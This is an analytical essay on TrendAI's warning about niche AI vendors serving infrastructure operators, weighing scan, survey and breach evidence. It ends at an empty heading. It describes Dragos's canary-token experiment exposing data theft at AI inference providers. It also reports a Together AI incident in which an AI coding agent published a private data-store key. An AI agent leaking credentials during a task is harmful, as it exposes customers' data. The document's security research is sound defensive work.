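# TrendAI's warning about niche AI tools and infrastructure operators

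## The warning and the terms needed to follow it

In September 2026 the security company TrendAI warned that niche, or little-known, AI tools create serious hazards for the infrastructure operators that use them. These operators run essential services such as power, water and health care. Geller (2026) reported the warning on 28 September in *Niche AI tools pose major cybersecurity risk to infrastructure operators*, an article for the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The vendors of these tools have often had little security scrutiny, so customers cannot easily learn how well a product is defended. The usual tools and processes for checking software were not designed with obscure AI services in mind. The research behind the warning included a public internet scan of 21.6 million web addresses and 4.6 million devices.

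The same TrendAI report covered other weak points in the AI industry, including vulnerable trust relationships and insecure core infrastructure. In security, a trust relationship usually means that one system accepts requests from another without checking again who is behind them. If an employee lets an AI assistant read her mailbox, anyone who takes over the assistant can read it too. Core AI infrastructure usually means the servers and software that run AI models. An earlier TrendAI report, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counted more than 6,000 AI-related vulnerabilities since 2018, with a record number in 2025. Such a count rises as more AI software is used and more people look for flaws in it, so it is weak evidence about any particular kind of vendor.

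### Who TrendAI is

TrendAI is the part of the Japanese security company Trend Micro that sells to businesses. Trend Micro (2026) announced the new name on 23 March. Two days later, it published *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026). The study surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision makers and concluded that organisations were pressing ahead with AI despite security and compliance risks they knew about. The September warning continues that theme but focuses on niche AI tools and infrastructure operators.

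The company also sells a remedy. Its main product is Vision One, a platform that security teams use to monitor their organization's systems. Trend Micro (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that the platform's annual recurring revenue grew 49% and made up 45% of the enterprise business's $1.3 billion total. Trend Micro says one component, AI Secure Access, controls how a customer's staff use public and private AI services. In its datasheet, the company offers to bring a "previously invisible risk" under control, and in *Proactively Secure Your AI Stacks* it promises customers that they can "identify and stop shadow AI". TrendAI lists industry and energy, health care and government among the sectors it serves, so an infrastructure operator who believes the warning is more likely to become a customer.

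That interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, and to be wary of words that nobody can measure, such as "serious". A seller also chooses which findings to publicise, and has little reason to publicise a study that found no problem. The warning may still be true. Security companies often have the tools to look where others can't, and the accuracy of a count from an internet scan doesn't depend on who paid for it. The interest matters most for the claim that existing checks miss these services, because the product is meant to fill that gap. It matters much less for the question of what a breach could do to a water supply, which engineers and public agencies can answer without TrendAI.

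### The terms, at a water utility

An *infrastructure operator* is an organisation that runs an essential service, whether it is owned by a council or a private firm. One example is a water utility that serves a town of 200,000 people and has a treatment works, forty pumping stations and an office building. The town's hospital, electricity company and telephone network are also infrastructure operators.

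The utility has two kinds of computer system. Its *information technology* (IT) handles email, billing and customer records. Its *operational technology* (OT) runs physical equipment. For example, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller starts a pump when the water in a storage tank falls below a set level. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes how energy, water and agricultural businesses use these controllers to control pumps and monitor processes. A billing failure loses the utility money and embarrasses it, but according to the US government advisory that Greig reports, an attack on a poorly protected controller could disrupt industrial processes, damage equipment or cause safety incidents.

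That advisory, from August 2026, is easy to confuse with TrendAI's warning because both concern AI and infrastructure. It dealt with hackers who used AI to write attack scripts against Siemens controllers, some of which their owners had left reachable from the internet. TrendAI's warning is about AI products that an operator's own staff use, and the harm that could follow if a vendor fails them. Evidence that attackers are getting better with AI does not show that a utility's AI suppliers are weak, though a capable attacker would make a weak supplier more dangerous.

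IT and OT are also less separate than their definitions suggest, because a service that touches only IT can still affect OT indirectly. The utility's office computers hold network diagrams, maintenance logs and lists of controller models. Leaking these documents would not stop the pumps that day, but an attacker could use them to learn how the control systems are laid out.

An *online software service* is software that runs on its supplier's computers and that customers reach through a browser or an app. Suppose the utility's engineers send cameras through the sewers and upload the video to a website that automatically marks cracked pipes. The video is then stored on machines the utility doesn't own and cannot inspect. The company behind the website is the *vendor*, here a start-up with twelve employees. A company that gives its service away is also a vendor, and its free users may have less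 contractual protection than its paying ones.

Whether a service counts as an AI service is partly a matter of convention, so two honest counts can differ widely. For Vision One, Trend Micro sorts public AI services into three groups: providers of models that developers build into their own software, such as Amazon Bedrock; platforms for building and training models, such as Hugging Face; and applications for ordinary users in which AI is the main function, such as ChatGPT or Grammarly. A cloud application counts as an AI service if its primary service falls into one of these groups. The sewer-video site clearly qualifies. A maintenance-planning package that gained a chatbot in its last update probably does not, even though it may now send the utility's records to an AI model. Trend Micro's own examples include a borderline case, Notion AI, which is a set of AI features inside a general workspace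 product.

A *niche AI service* is an AI product from a vendor that few customers use and few outsiders have examined. One example is the sewer-video site, which has thirty utilities as customers and no published security research about it. Small numbers and lack of examination usually go together, but a small vendor may pay for a thorough independent audit, and a consumer app may gain a million users before any researcher looks at it. The warning depends mainly on the lack of examination. The example also suggests why infrastructure operators might use such vendors more often than, say, law firms do, since few companies build software for finding cracks in sewers and the best one may be tiny.

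*Vetting* means the checks an organisation makes on a product and its vendor before allowing the product to be used, and again afterwards. Before the utility signs with the start-up, its security officer might send the start-up a questionnaire, ask for an auditor's report and schedule a second review for the following year. The officer can do this only if someone has told them about the purchase.

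*Shadow AI* means AI services that staff use without their organisation's knowledge or approval. For example, an engineer who is tired of taking minutes may open a free account with an AI transcription site and use it to record the weekly meeting about pump faults. Trend Micro describes the same pattern, with employees relying on public AI services and departments trying out new tools outside the established IT processes. As a result, many organisations don't have a clear picture of which AI applications are in use.

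Shadow AI and niche AI overlap and are easily confused. An employee who pastes a customer complaint into ChatGPT on a private account is using shadow AI, but ChatGPT isn't a niche service. The sewer-video site is niche, but using it under a signed contract isn't shadow AI. A survey showing that most staff use unapproved chatbots is therefore little evidence of how many use obscure ones.

### The argument in four premises

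Geller reports the warning as a set of findings, not as an argument. The version below is a reconstruction, and its wording is not TrendAI's.

1. Infrastructure operators use niche AI services.
2. The security of the vendors behind these services is largely unknown or poor.
3. Existing vetting misses the services or misjudges them.
4. A failure at such a vendor can seriously harm an operator.

Conclusion: niche AI services pose a major risk to infrastructure operators.

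The first three premises stay close to Geller's account. The fourth is implicit in it, since a hazard is serious only if it can have serious consequences. The word "major" comes from the headline.

If operators hardly use these services, the first premise fails, and the vendors' weaknesses affect other customers instead. If the vendors are secure, the second fails, and a utility could use fifty of them unvetted without harm. If the services are cut off from anything important, the fourth fails. An employee who has an obscure website draft a colleague's retirement speech exposes only the speech, but the same website with standing permission to read the maintenance department's files could expose those too. The fourth premise therefore depends more on what a service can reach than on what it does.

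The second premise joins two claims, "unknown" and "poor", that need different evidence. "Unknown" is closer to Geller's report, where the complaint is that customers have difficulty judging how well a product is protected. This is a real problem for a security officer, who has to approve or reject a purchase with little information. But many of the unexamined vendors may be careful. Showing that their security is poor would require testing a sample of them, preferably alongside a sample of well-known vendors, because a flaw found in both groups would be a problem with AI services in general.

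The third premise, about vetting, explains why operators would keep using vendors that a good check would have rejected; poor checks do not themselves cause breaches. The argument depends on this premise less than it seems to, since a utility can vet a service properly, learn that the vendor is weak, and buy anyway because its engineers want the product. The organisations in Trend Micro's March study were going ahead despite risks they knew about, and better detection alone would not fix such decisions. The premise still matters because many organisations rely on ordinary checks. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that, in a survey of over 300 security professionals, organisations most often secured AI with the general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made for AI. If those general tools overlook niche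 services, many organisations have little else to catch them, though the survey does not establish that the tools do overlook them.

One objection to this reasoning is that obscurity also protects vendors, since one with thirty customers offers an attacker less than one with thirty million. Industrial systems have long had some protection of this kind. Alspach (2026) notes in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that the expertise and effort needed to attack OT often discouraged hackers, and reports experts' view that powerful AI models are now dramatically lowering that barrier. Niche AI vendors are not OT, and many run on ordinary web technology that never took rare skills to attack, so they may have had less of this protection to begin with. Still, the objection somewhat weakens any argument that a tool will be broken into just because nobody has examined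 it.

Even if we grant all four premises, judging whether the risk is "major" takes some arithmetic. Suppose the utility uses 20 niche AI services, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the breaches as independent. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If only one of the 20 services can reach anything important, the yearly chance of serious harm is still 2%. For one utility, this may be tolerable compared with burst mains and ordinary ransomware, the malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment. Across a thousand such utilities, it comes to about 20 serious incidents a year, which a national regulator would be unlikely to consider minor. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because several small vendors may build on the same model provider or hosting company. A single failure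 there could then affect many services and many utilities at once.

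## How many AI services exist and who uses them

To test the first premise, that infrastructure operators use niche AI services, we need a definition of "niche" that lets us count these services, and evidence about both the services and their users.

### What counts as niche

People call software niche for at least four reasons: it has few users, its vendor is young or small, it does one narrow job, or it is missing from application catalogues. An *application catalogue* is a list of known online services, with a category and often a risk score for each, that a security product uses to recognise traffic and block some of it. The sewer-video start-up probably fits all four descriptions, but other services can fit only some of them. A ten-person company can have a million users, and the people who maintain a catalogue can overlook a service that is popular in only one country.

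A service counts as niche here only if its vendor has few customers and has had little examination by outsiders, including auditors, security researchers and other customers' security staff. Neither condition has a numerical threshold. Thirty customers is few and thirty million is not, and between those the practical test is whether a new customer could reasonably rely on earlier customers having checked. A young vendor, a narrow function or a gap in a catalogue suggests that a service may be niche, but none of these is part of the definition. Because both conditions apply to the vendor, a Microsoft product that hardly anyone uses is not niche.

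The table applies all this to five invented services that the water utility might use.

| Service | Few users | Young or small vendor | Narrow function | Missing from catalogues | Niche |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription app by one developer, with 200 users | Yes | Yes | One task, any industry | Probably | Yes |
| Two-year-old start-up with forty large customers, including banks | Yes | Yes | Varies | Possibly | Usually not |
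| Website that drafts permit applications with a famous model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| AI assistant inside familiar office software | No | No | No | The feature may be | No |
| Popular open-source AI agent on the utility's own server | No | No vendor runs it | No | Often | No |

The start-up has few customers, but the banks probably had their own security staff examine it before they signed. The utility can learn a good deal if the start-up shares the results. Otherwise, it knows little more about the start-up than about the one-person app, and the start-up is effectively niche for its purposes.

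If the transcription app suddenly became popular, it would no longer meet the definition of niche, even though the utility's security officer would know no more about it.

An employee types a project's details into the permit website, and the website's server adds instructions and forwards the text to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. This makes the provider a *subprocessor*, another company to which a vendor passes its customers' data. Researchers have studied the famous models at length, but the utility can't learn from their work who can open the permit website's database. The utility also can't see the provider's involvement in its own network logs, which record only the connection to the website, because the website's server is what contacts the provider.

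Trend Micro counts a product as an AI service only if AI is its primary service, which excludes office software with added AI features, such as a project tracker with an assistant. The trade site DQ Channels, reporting on traffic data from the security company Zscaler, names Atlassian as a leading source of this embedded AI activity because of features in Jira and Confluence. Vendors may switch these features on by default, and older security systems may not monitor them. An operator can therefore miss AI that comes from large, well-examined companies.

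The open-source agent falls outside the definition because no vendor holds the utility's data. If it leaks something, that is probably because the utility set it up badly or never updated it. Several of the best-known counts of "exposed AI" consist mainly of software like this.

### What each way of counting can show

An internet scanner sends requests to many addresses and records the responses. If one address returned the login page of the sewer-video site, that would show that the site exists, but not who logs in. A scan can also overcount, because one product may respond at hundreds of addresses and some machines are not what they appear to be. In August 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys (2026) removed hosts from its count of industrial devices after a closer look suggested that some were probably not real ones.

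Network traffic is better evidence of use. A company that filters web traffic for its customers can record that someone at the utility opened the sewer-video site on Tuesday and uploaded two gigabytes. But its records cover only its own customers and leave out an engineer who uses a private phone. It also usually identifies services by matching them against a catalogue, so it may miss obscure ones. An inventory of installed programs would be worse evidence, because services used in a browser don't need to be installed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Web-Based AI Usage Surge Shifts Global Internet Traffic Patterns* reports that about 80% of generative AI use took place in a browser, according to a study by Menlo Security, which sells browser security. The study covered hundreds of organisations over 30 days in May and June 2025.

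Surveys can cover AI use on personal phones and people's reasons for choosing a tool, but they measure only what respondents know and will admit. An engineer may not disclose a free account, and a manager may not know about it.

Researchers can also consult public directories. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX examined 15,465 listed MCP servers, which connect AI tools to data and other software. Some of the listings involved expired domains, so a listing does not prove that a working service exists.

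The number of AI services in use is a poor guide to how many people use them. If 950 of an operator's 1,000 employees use only ChatGPT and the other 50 each use a different obscure service, the operator uses 51 services and 98% of them are niche, although 95% of its staff have never used a niche one. The security officer has good reason to care about the 50 niche services, since each is run by a separate company that may hold the operator's data. But quoting only the 98% would still give a badly wrong picture of how the staff work.

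### TrendAI's scan

TrendAI's September report, *Aftershocks*, covers the first half of 2026. Its internet scan of web addresses and devices found 43,175 AI items, according to Geller. Moneycab's *KI-Angriffe treffen im ersten Halbjahr 2026 nicht das Modell, sondern sein Umfeld* (2026), a Swiss news report in German, describes them as "AI-related service instances" across 25 industries and reports that 1,468 tools were used in only one industry.

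An instance could be one running copy of a program, in which case a popular program would appear thousands of times, or one product seen in one industry. Either way, there are fewer than 43,175 different AI services, perhaps far fewer.

It is unclear what the 4.6 million "devices" are, and the answer affects what can be concluded from the scan. They may be machines that answered requests from the public internet, as Geller's wording suggests. In that case, TrendAI found services that exist and needed another step to link each one to an industry. But Moneycab lists TrendAI's telemetry, the data its security products send back from customers' systems, among the report's sources. If the devices are customers' computers and the web addresses are places those computers connected to, the 43,175 instances are evidence of use, but only by TrendAI's customers, who may not resemble operators in general.

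The breakdown by industry fits the telemetry reading better, because a security company knows what business its customers are in. An outside scanner has to infer who owns a machine, often from registration records that can mislead. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 70% of the industrial control systems Censys found on the internet sit on consumer and mobile networks, where the records name the network carrier and not the operator of the equipment. An AI start-up that rents its servers from Amazon poses a similar problem, and even identifying the start-up would not reveal which utilities had signed up for its service.

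It is also unclear how TrendAI tied its findings to infrastructure organisations. The 25 industries probably include some that run essential services, but the total does not show how many of the instances belong to them. One finding does concern infrastructure directly. Moneycab reports that TrendAI found 1,467 exposed MCP servers, some of which gave access to patient data without a login. Those servers put health data at risk, but the finding does not identify their owners, which could be hospitals, software suppliers or research groups.

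The count of 1,468 single-industry tools is only a rough measure of niche services because it mixes specialised products with products that TrendAI rarely saw. A tool with only one observed customer will always appear in just one industry, even if it is a general transcription app. The sewer-video site, on the other hand, would drop out of the count if a construction company also became a customer. The count also doesn't show how many of the tools lack outside examination. It does suggest that hundreds of specialised AI tools exist and are in use.

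### Other counts of AI services

The Censys figures are larger and better explained. According to Pogorelec, the company found AI-related software at 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63% in nine months. The number of exposed industrial control systems rose by about 4% over two and a half years, from roughly 129,000 to 134,000. The yearly growth rates are about 92% for AI-related software and 1.5% for industrial control systems.

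Censys looked for 44 products, and two dominate the results. n8n, which automates work by passing data between other applications, accounts for 113,926 of the addresses, or 43%. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people install on their own machines and can connect to their personal accounts. Its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) gives a figure of more than 54,000. If that figure dates from July, like the total in the same article, then the number of exposed panels had fallen by over a third since April, and OpenClaw alone still accounts for about half of the nine-month increase.

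These numbers are very weak evidence about niche vendors. Neither n8n nor OpenClaw is obscure, and users run the exposed copies themselves. The sewer-video site would appear in this count only if it ran one of the 44 products. The Censys data does show how quickly AI software can spread before anyone has an inventory of it. Censys's chief executive, Zakir Durumeric, told Sabin that companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began building their own AI applications.

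Other scans give quite different totals. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, less than a seventh of the Censys total. TrendAI counted 12,461 openly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. TrendAI's earlier report, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, says only that "a significant number" of AI servers were exposed and ran outdated software, so it can't be compared with these figures. The totals do not necessarily conflict, because each depends on which products the researchers looked for and what they counted as one item. A single figure for "exposed AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was counted.

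Zscaler's data is closer to the question because it records use. The company analysed 989.3 billion AI and machine-learning transactions that about 9,000 organisations generated during 2025. The average organisation generated around 300,000 a day, so a transaction must often be an automatic exchange between programs rather than a person asking a question. DQ Channels reports more than 3,400 applications and 91% yearly growth in activity. Zscaler's *AI at Internet Scale* (2026) reports 83% growth in transactions and a rise from 875 to 3,500 applications. It is not clear why the two growth rates differ.

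If the figures for applications and traffic cover the same year, the number of applications quadrupled while traffic less than doubled, so the average application accounted for a little under half as much traffic as before. Staff may have been trying many small services alongside a few big ones, or Zscaler may have become better at recognising AI applications and so found more of them in the same traffic. Probably both happened. Even so, 3,400 recognised applications across 9,000 organisations is good evidence that companies use many more AI products than the handful most people could name.

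### The largest services and the rest

How use divides between the largest providers and the rest is harder to establish, but the limited evidence mostly points towards concentration. Cawley (2026), in *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic leads AI spending among small British businesses, with OpenAI not far behind. In Zscaler's data, ChatGPT alone accounted for 410 million violations of customers' data-protection rules, including attempts to share source code and medical records. Neither finding measures market share. Spending figures leave out free accounts, through which staff can easily try an unknown service, and ChatGPT's high violation count may partly reflect how closely companies monitor it.

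Hale (2026) gives another reason for doubt, reporting in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* that the number of AI tools in use per small business rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. If the typical firm uses one or two tools, and those are usually famous ones, the thousands of other products on the market don't affect most firms. An infrastructure operator may be different. A water utility has hundreds of employees in very different jobs, and its specialised work gives it more reason to seek out specialised software. A small rural water company, though, might be much more like Hale's businesses.

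Figures by infrastructure sector are even scarcer. DQ Channels lists the leading sectors for AI traffic in India as technology and communication, manufacturing, services, and finance and insurance. The list combines communications companies, which run essential services, with technology firms. Energy, water and health care are absent from the list, but this does not show that they use little AI, because a sector with few organisations can produce less traffic even if each one uses AI heavily.

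Infrastructure operators therefore very likely use at least some niche AI services. There are thousands of AI products, including more than a thousand that TrendAI saw in only one industry, and hospitals, utilities and telephone companies are unlikely to have avoided all of them. Stronger claims, such as that the typical operator depends on a dozen niche vendors, have no comparable support. A fairly simple study could record which AI services staff at a sample of operators use over a month, then check how many of the vendors have been independently examined. A company with TrendAI's access to customers' systems could probably do most of this work.

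### Why operators let unvetted services in

Companies adopt some AI services because managers feel they cannot refuse. In its March survey, Trend Micro found that 67% of decision makers had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said that keeping pace with competitors and internal demand had taken priority. It is unclear whether this is a share of all 3,700 respondents (about 530 people) or of those who had felt pressure (about 350).

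These managers had noticed a risk, so better detection alone would not have helped them. The 67% may include managers who felt pressure but resisted it, and even someone who once argued with a colleague about Microsoft's assistant. The published results do not separate niche products from famous ones, or infrastructure operators from other organisations. Pressure to keep up with competitors may even favour famous products, because directors read about them. An obscure tool seems more likely to arrive because an engineer needs it for a particular job.

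Trend Micro suggests a link between the two. It says that when leaders order an AI rollout and the security team can only react, the result is often workarounds and more shadow AI. At the utility, for example, the security officer might spend the spring checking the assistant the board chose for the whole company. A request to approve a transcription app might then wait two months, and the engineer who made it might open a free account. The survey also found that only 38% of organisations had comprehensive AI policies, while many others were still drafting theirs. Without a finished policy, the engineer may have no rule to consult before signing up.

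## How secure little-known AI vendors are

The warning's second premise is that niche AI vendors' security is largely unknown or poor. A lack of scrutiny makes any judgement of a vendor less certain, but it is not evidence that the vendor's security is weak.

### Why uncertainty can justify caution

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, half of all unexamined vendors are careful and have a 1% chance of a breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 9% chance. A utility that cannot tell them apart faces an average chance of 5%. A well-examined competitor with a 3% chance is therefore the better choice, even though half of the unexamined vendors are safer. If only one unexamined vendor in ten is careless, the average falls to 1.8% and the unexamined vendor is the better choice. The case for caution thus depends on how common careless vendors are, which researchers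 can try to measure.

Uncertainty is also a reason to look more closely before buying. If a breach would cost the utility £500,000, choosing a careful vendor over a careless one would save it £40,000 a year on average in this example. That easily justifies a check costing a few thousand pounds, which wouldn't be worthwhile for a low-stakes tool such as a website that drafts retirement speeches.

A vendor's silence about its security is weak evidence too. A company with a good audit report has good reason to show it to customers, so companies that show nothing are probably somewhat less secure on average. The difference may be small, because a small company may be unable to afford an audit and many customers never ask for one. According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British security think tank, users of AI may have neither the contractual leverage nor the technical means to check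 their suppliers, so trust is "frequently assumed rather than verified". That applies to large suppliers as well as small ones.

### Black Kite's scan of 18,160 AI companies

Black Kite (2026), which sells security ratings of companies' suppliers, has made the largest attempt to measure AI vendors' security. Its *2026 AI Supply Chain Report*, published on 10 November, examined 18,160 companies whose main product is built on AI and found at least one critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2% of them, or about 6,200. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that nearly half of the companies with a recorded headcount have ten or fewer employees. The study therefore covers many firms like the sewer-video start-up, which most counts of exposed AI software leave out.

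Black Kite looked at all of these companies from the outside. Its scanner connects to a company's public systems, works out which version of each program is running, and compares the versions with lists of known flaws. If the start-up's web server is running version 2.4 of a program, and every version before 2.5 has a critical flaw, Black Kite flags the start-up. It does not try to break in through the flaw, which would be illegal in most countries without the company's permission.

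"Critical" normally means a score of at least 9.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Black Kite presumably uses the word in that sense. The score reflects how much damage a flaw could do and how easy it is to exploit in principle, not how likely an attacker is to use it against a particular company. In May, Black Kite (2026) reported in its *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report* that only 58 of the more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025 were genuine, discoverable and exploitable threats to companies' supply chains. A vendor with a critical flaw is therefore behind on its maintenance but may not be in much immediate danger.

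Most of the flaws are probably in ordinary software. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites Trend Micro's count of just over 2,100 AI-related flaws in 2025, of which only 124 were critical. Black Kite's chief research officer, Ferhat Dikbiyik, told Hinton that AI suppliers were failing in ordinary ways, not exotic ones.

The study also covered several other signs of weak security. The company counts marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

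| Finding | Share | Companies | Why it may not mean a breach is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical unpatched flaw | 34.2% | About 6,200 | The vendor may have fixed the flaw without changing the version number |
| Flaw that attackers are known to have used somewhere | 9.8% | 1,771 | Over half of these companies have a flaw that can take a site offline but exposes no data |
| Weak protection against forged email | 61.7% | About 11,200 | It helps someone impersonate the vendor but does not open its systems |
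| Staff logins in data stolen by malware | 6.8% | About 1,200 | The logins may no longer work |
| High susceptibility to ransomware | 29.7% | About 5,400 | This is a score that Black Kite calculates, not an observed event |
| Addresses linked to networks of hijacked computers | 6.5% | 1,176 | Black Kite treats this as a reason to ask questions |
| Unusual network activity | 44.3% | 8,037 | A large backup could cause a spike in outgoing data |

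Dikbiyik described a flagged flaw as "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". Black Kite checked how many flagged companies were actually exposed to one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets an attacker overload a web server but works only if a certain feature is switched on. Based on version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared to have the flaw. Black Kite confirmed that 963 were exposed and found the feature switched off at 1,059, so 48% of the companies it could check were exposed. It couldn't check the other 880 because they were behind intermediary networks that hid whether the feature was on.

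If the same proportion applied to the critical flaws, the 34.2% would fall to about 16%. The actual figure would probably differ, because each flaw has its own conditions and Dikbiyik called Rapid Reset "the stricter case". But the result is a good reason to read 34.2% as the share of vendors that need a closer look.

The scan can also miss serious problems. From outside, Black Kite cannot see whether all twelve of the start-up's employees can open the utility's videos, whether the start-up deletes old footage, or whether it would notice a theft. It also cannot see flaws that appear only after login, such as one that lets a customer view another customer's videos by changing a number in the web address. A start-up that rents nearly everything from a large cloud company may leave the scan very little to examine, so a clean result is weak evidence that it handles data safely.

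The 34.2% should also be compared with figures for other groups, since organisations of all kinds are slow to fix flaws. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from Detectify, a security scanning company, on 1,293 firms. Between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. Tenable, another security company, cites a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, which had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers. The median time to install a fix was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026) reports a finding by the cloud security company Orca that 81.2% of companies running AI software packages had at least one known flaw in them.

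These figures are not directly comparable with Black Kite's, because Orca counted flaws of any severity and the other two measured how quickly organisations fix flaws, not how many organisations have one. The figures do suggest that AI vendors could have a high rate of unpatched flaws and still be no worse than their customers.

### The Dragos experiment with planted secrets

Another way to test vendors is to send them planted data and see whether anyone uses it. Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, did this between July and November 2026. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). His team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained *canary tokens*, which are pieces of data, such as a unique web address or credential, that raise an alert when someone uses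 them.

The team tested the companies that process prompts, most of which ordinary users never deal with directly. An *inference provider* runs AI models on its own computers and charges for each request. A *router* such as OpenRouter passes requests from many customers to providers. Marketplaces also let individual sellers offer access to models, and the cheapest seller gets the request. The permit-drafting website that the utility's staff use could depend on any of these.

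KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how Dragos traced an alert. Each prompt contained unique keys to accounts at Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded every attempt to use them. Dragos could therefore match a login attempt to the prompt someone had read, and to the model, router and privacy setting it had chosen for that request.

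That is enough to identify the leak when a prompt goes straight to one provider. When a prompt passed through several companies, Dragos also needed to know the route. It put the address of an image in its requests, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address and when it did so. It also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router adds its own wrapping to the error message returned by the company behind it. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

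The experiment found attackers stealing data at three hosting providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to create new users. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, because keys sent to both were used together from a single rented server.

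Some of the stolen prompts had been sent with Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a setting that is supposed to stop the provider from routinely storing requests after processing them. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, a promise not to store data could not have protected those prompts.

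In other cases, customers' prompts were exposed without a break-in. Some marketplace sellers offered models at the lowest price, switched on logging and read what customers sent. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried them on Dragos's servers. Dragos also found a router passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without customers' knowledge.

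The clearest case of an ignored setting involved a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name. The lab's systems opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection". This alone doesn't prove that the prompts were kept, because an automatic security check could also open a link. But 24 days after one prompt was sent, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so somebody must have stored the full link.

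OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the router had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (the connection points for particular models), some of them only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Two days later, the Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had been extracting web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, and opening some of those addresses. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax has switched off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed, and that it found no sign of prompts or answers reaching outsiders apart from the opened links.

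The experiment is better evidence for the second premise than a scan because it caught people using stolen data. It also shows that a provider can be wrong about its own security, so even an honest answer to a customer's questionnaire may be false. But it doesn't give a breach rate, because the number of companies Dragos tested can't be worked out from the number of prompts or routes. The count of three is also a minimum, since a thief who copied the prompts but never touched the bait wouldn't have triggered an alert.

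Nor did the experiment establish that small providers do worse. Dragos has not named the three breached companies, so outsiders can't sort them by size. Three providers have publicly confirmed incidents, described by Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos: Prompts bei KI-Anbietern abgegriffen*, but it is unclear how they overlap with those three:

- Together AI, one of the better-known hosts of open models, said that an AI coding agent had published a digital key to a private data store. Someone used it to download saved samples of customers' prompts and search them for credentials.
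- Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that was running without its full protections, and could read requests to one model for about two and a half weeks.
- Novita said that a routing error had sent some requests on to MiniMax when customers had not expected it.

Cornelißen also reports that a large US provider opened a secret link more than two months after the only request that contained it. Leaks and unexpected uses of data therefore occurred at both well-known and obscure companies. The individual marketplace sellers do look worse than the other providers, but they are only one kind of small vendor. A start-up with an office, a contract and thirty utilities as customers has much more to lose by reading its customers' data.

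The experiment tested the companies behind AI products, not niche products themselves. Its results matter for the utility mainly because a small vendor may use a cheap provider or a router to save money. Even if the vendor protects its own website well, it could still send the utility's text to a company that leaks it.

### AI endpoints without a login gate

The Mysterium VPN scan looks alarming by comparison. Paganini reports that only 2% of the 36,769 exposed AI endpoints it found, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate.

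HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to request web pages. A server with an HTTP authentication gate refuses a stranger's request and asks for credentials. Many secure services don't work like this. The sewer-video site shows everyone a home page with a login form and requires a password only to open a video. An interface for programs may let any visitor read its description but require a key to run a model. A simple test for a gate would count both as having none. Other endpoints, such as a university's demonstration of a translation model, are public on purpose, and some may be decoys that researchers set up to study attackers.

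The 98% figure could still be close to the truth for some kinds of software. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, does not require a login by default, so anyone who finds an exposed copy can often use it. A researcher has to send a request and see whether private data or a working model comes back to tell real openings from harmless ones, which is legally risky. TrendAI's finding that some exposed MCP servers gave access to patient data without a login is stronger evidence of danger than the 98% figure, although it concerns fewer machines.

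*The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025), by the security company UpGuard, describes a confirmed case at a little-known vendor, the Russian chatbot company My Jedai. Its exposed database held 341 collections of documents for use by chatbots. Many contained only public material, but one contained thousands of survey responses from 571 members of a programme run by the design company Canva, with their email addresses. One case can't show how common such mistakes are among little-known vendors. The Mysterium scan can't either, because it counted endpoints, not vendors, and hobbyists, universities and large companies run exposed AI software too.

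### Whether small vendors are worse than large ones

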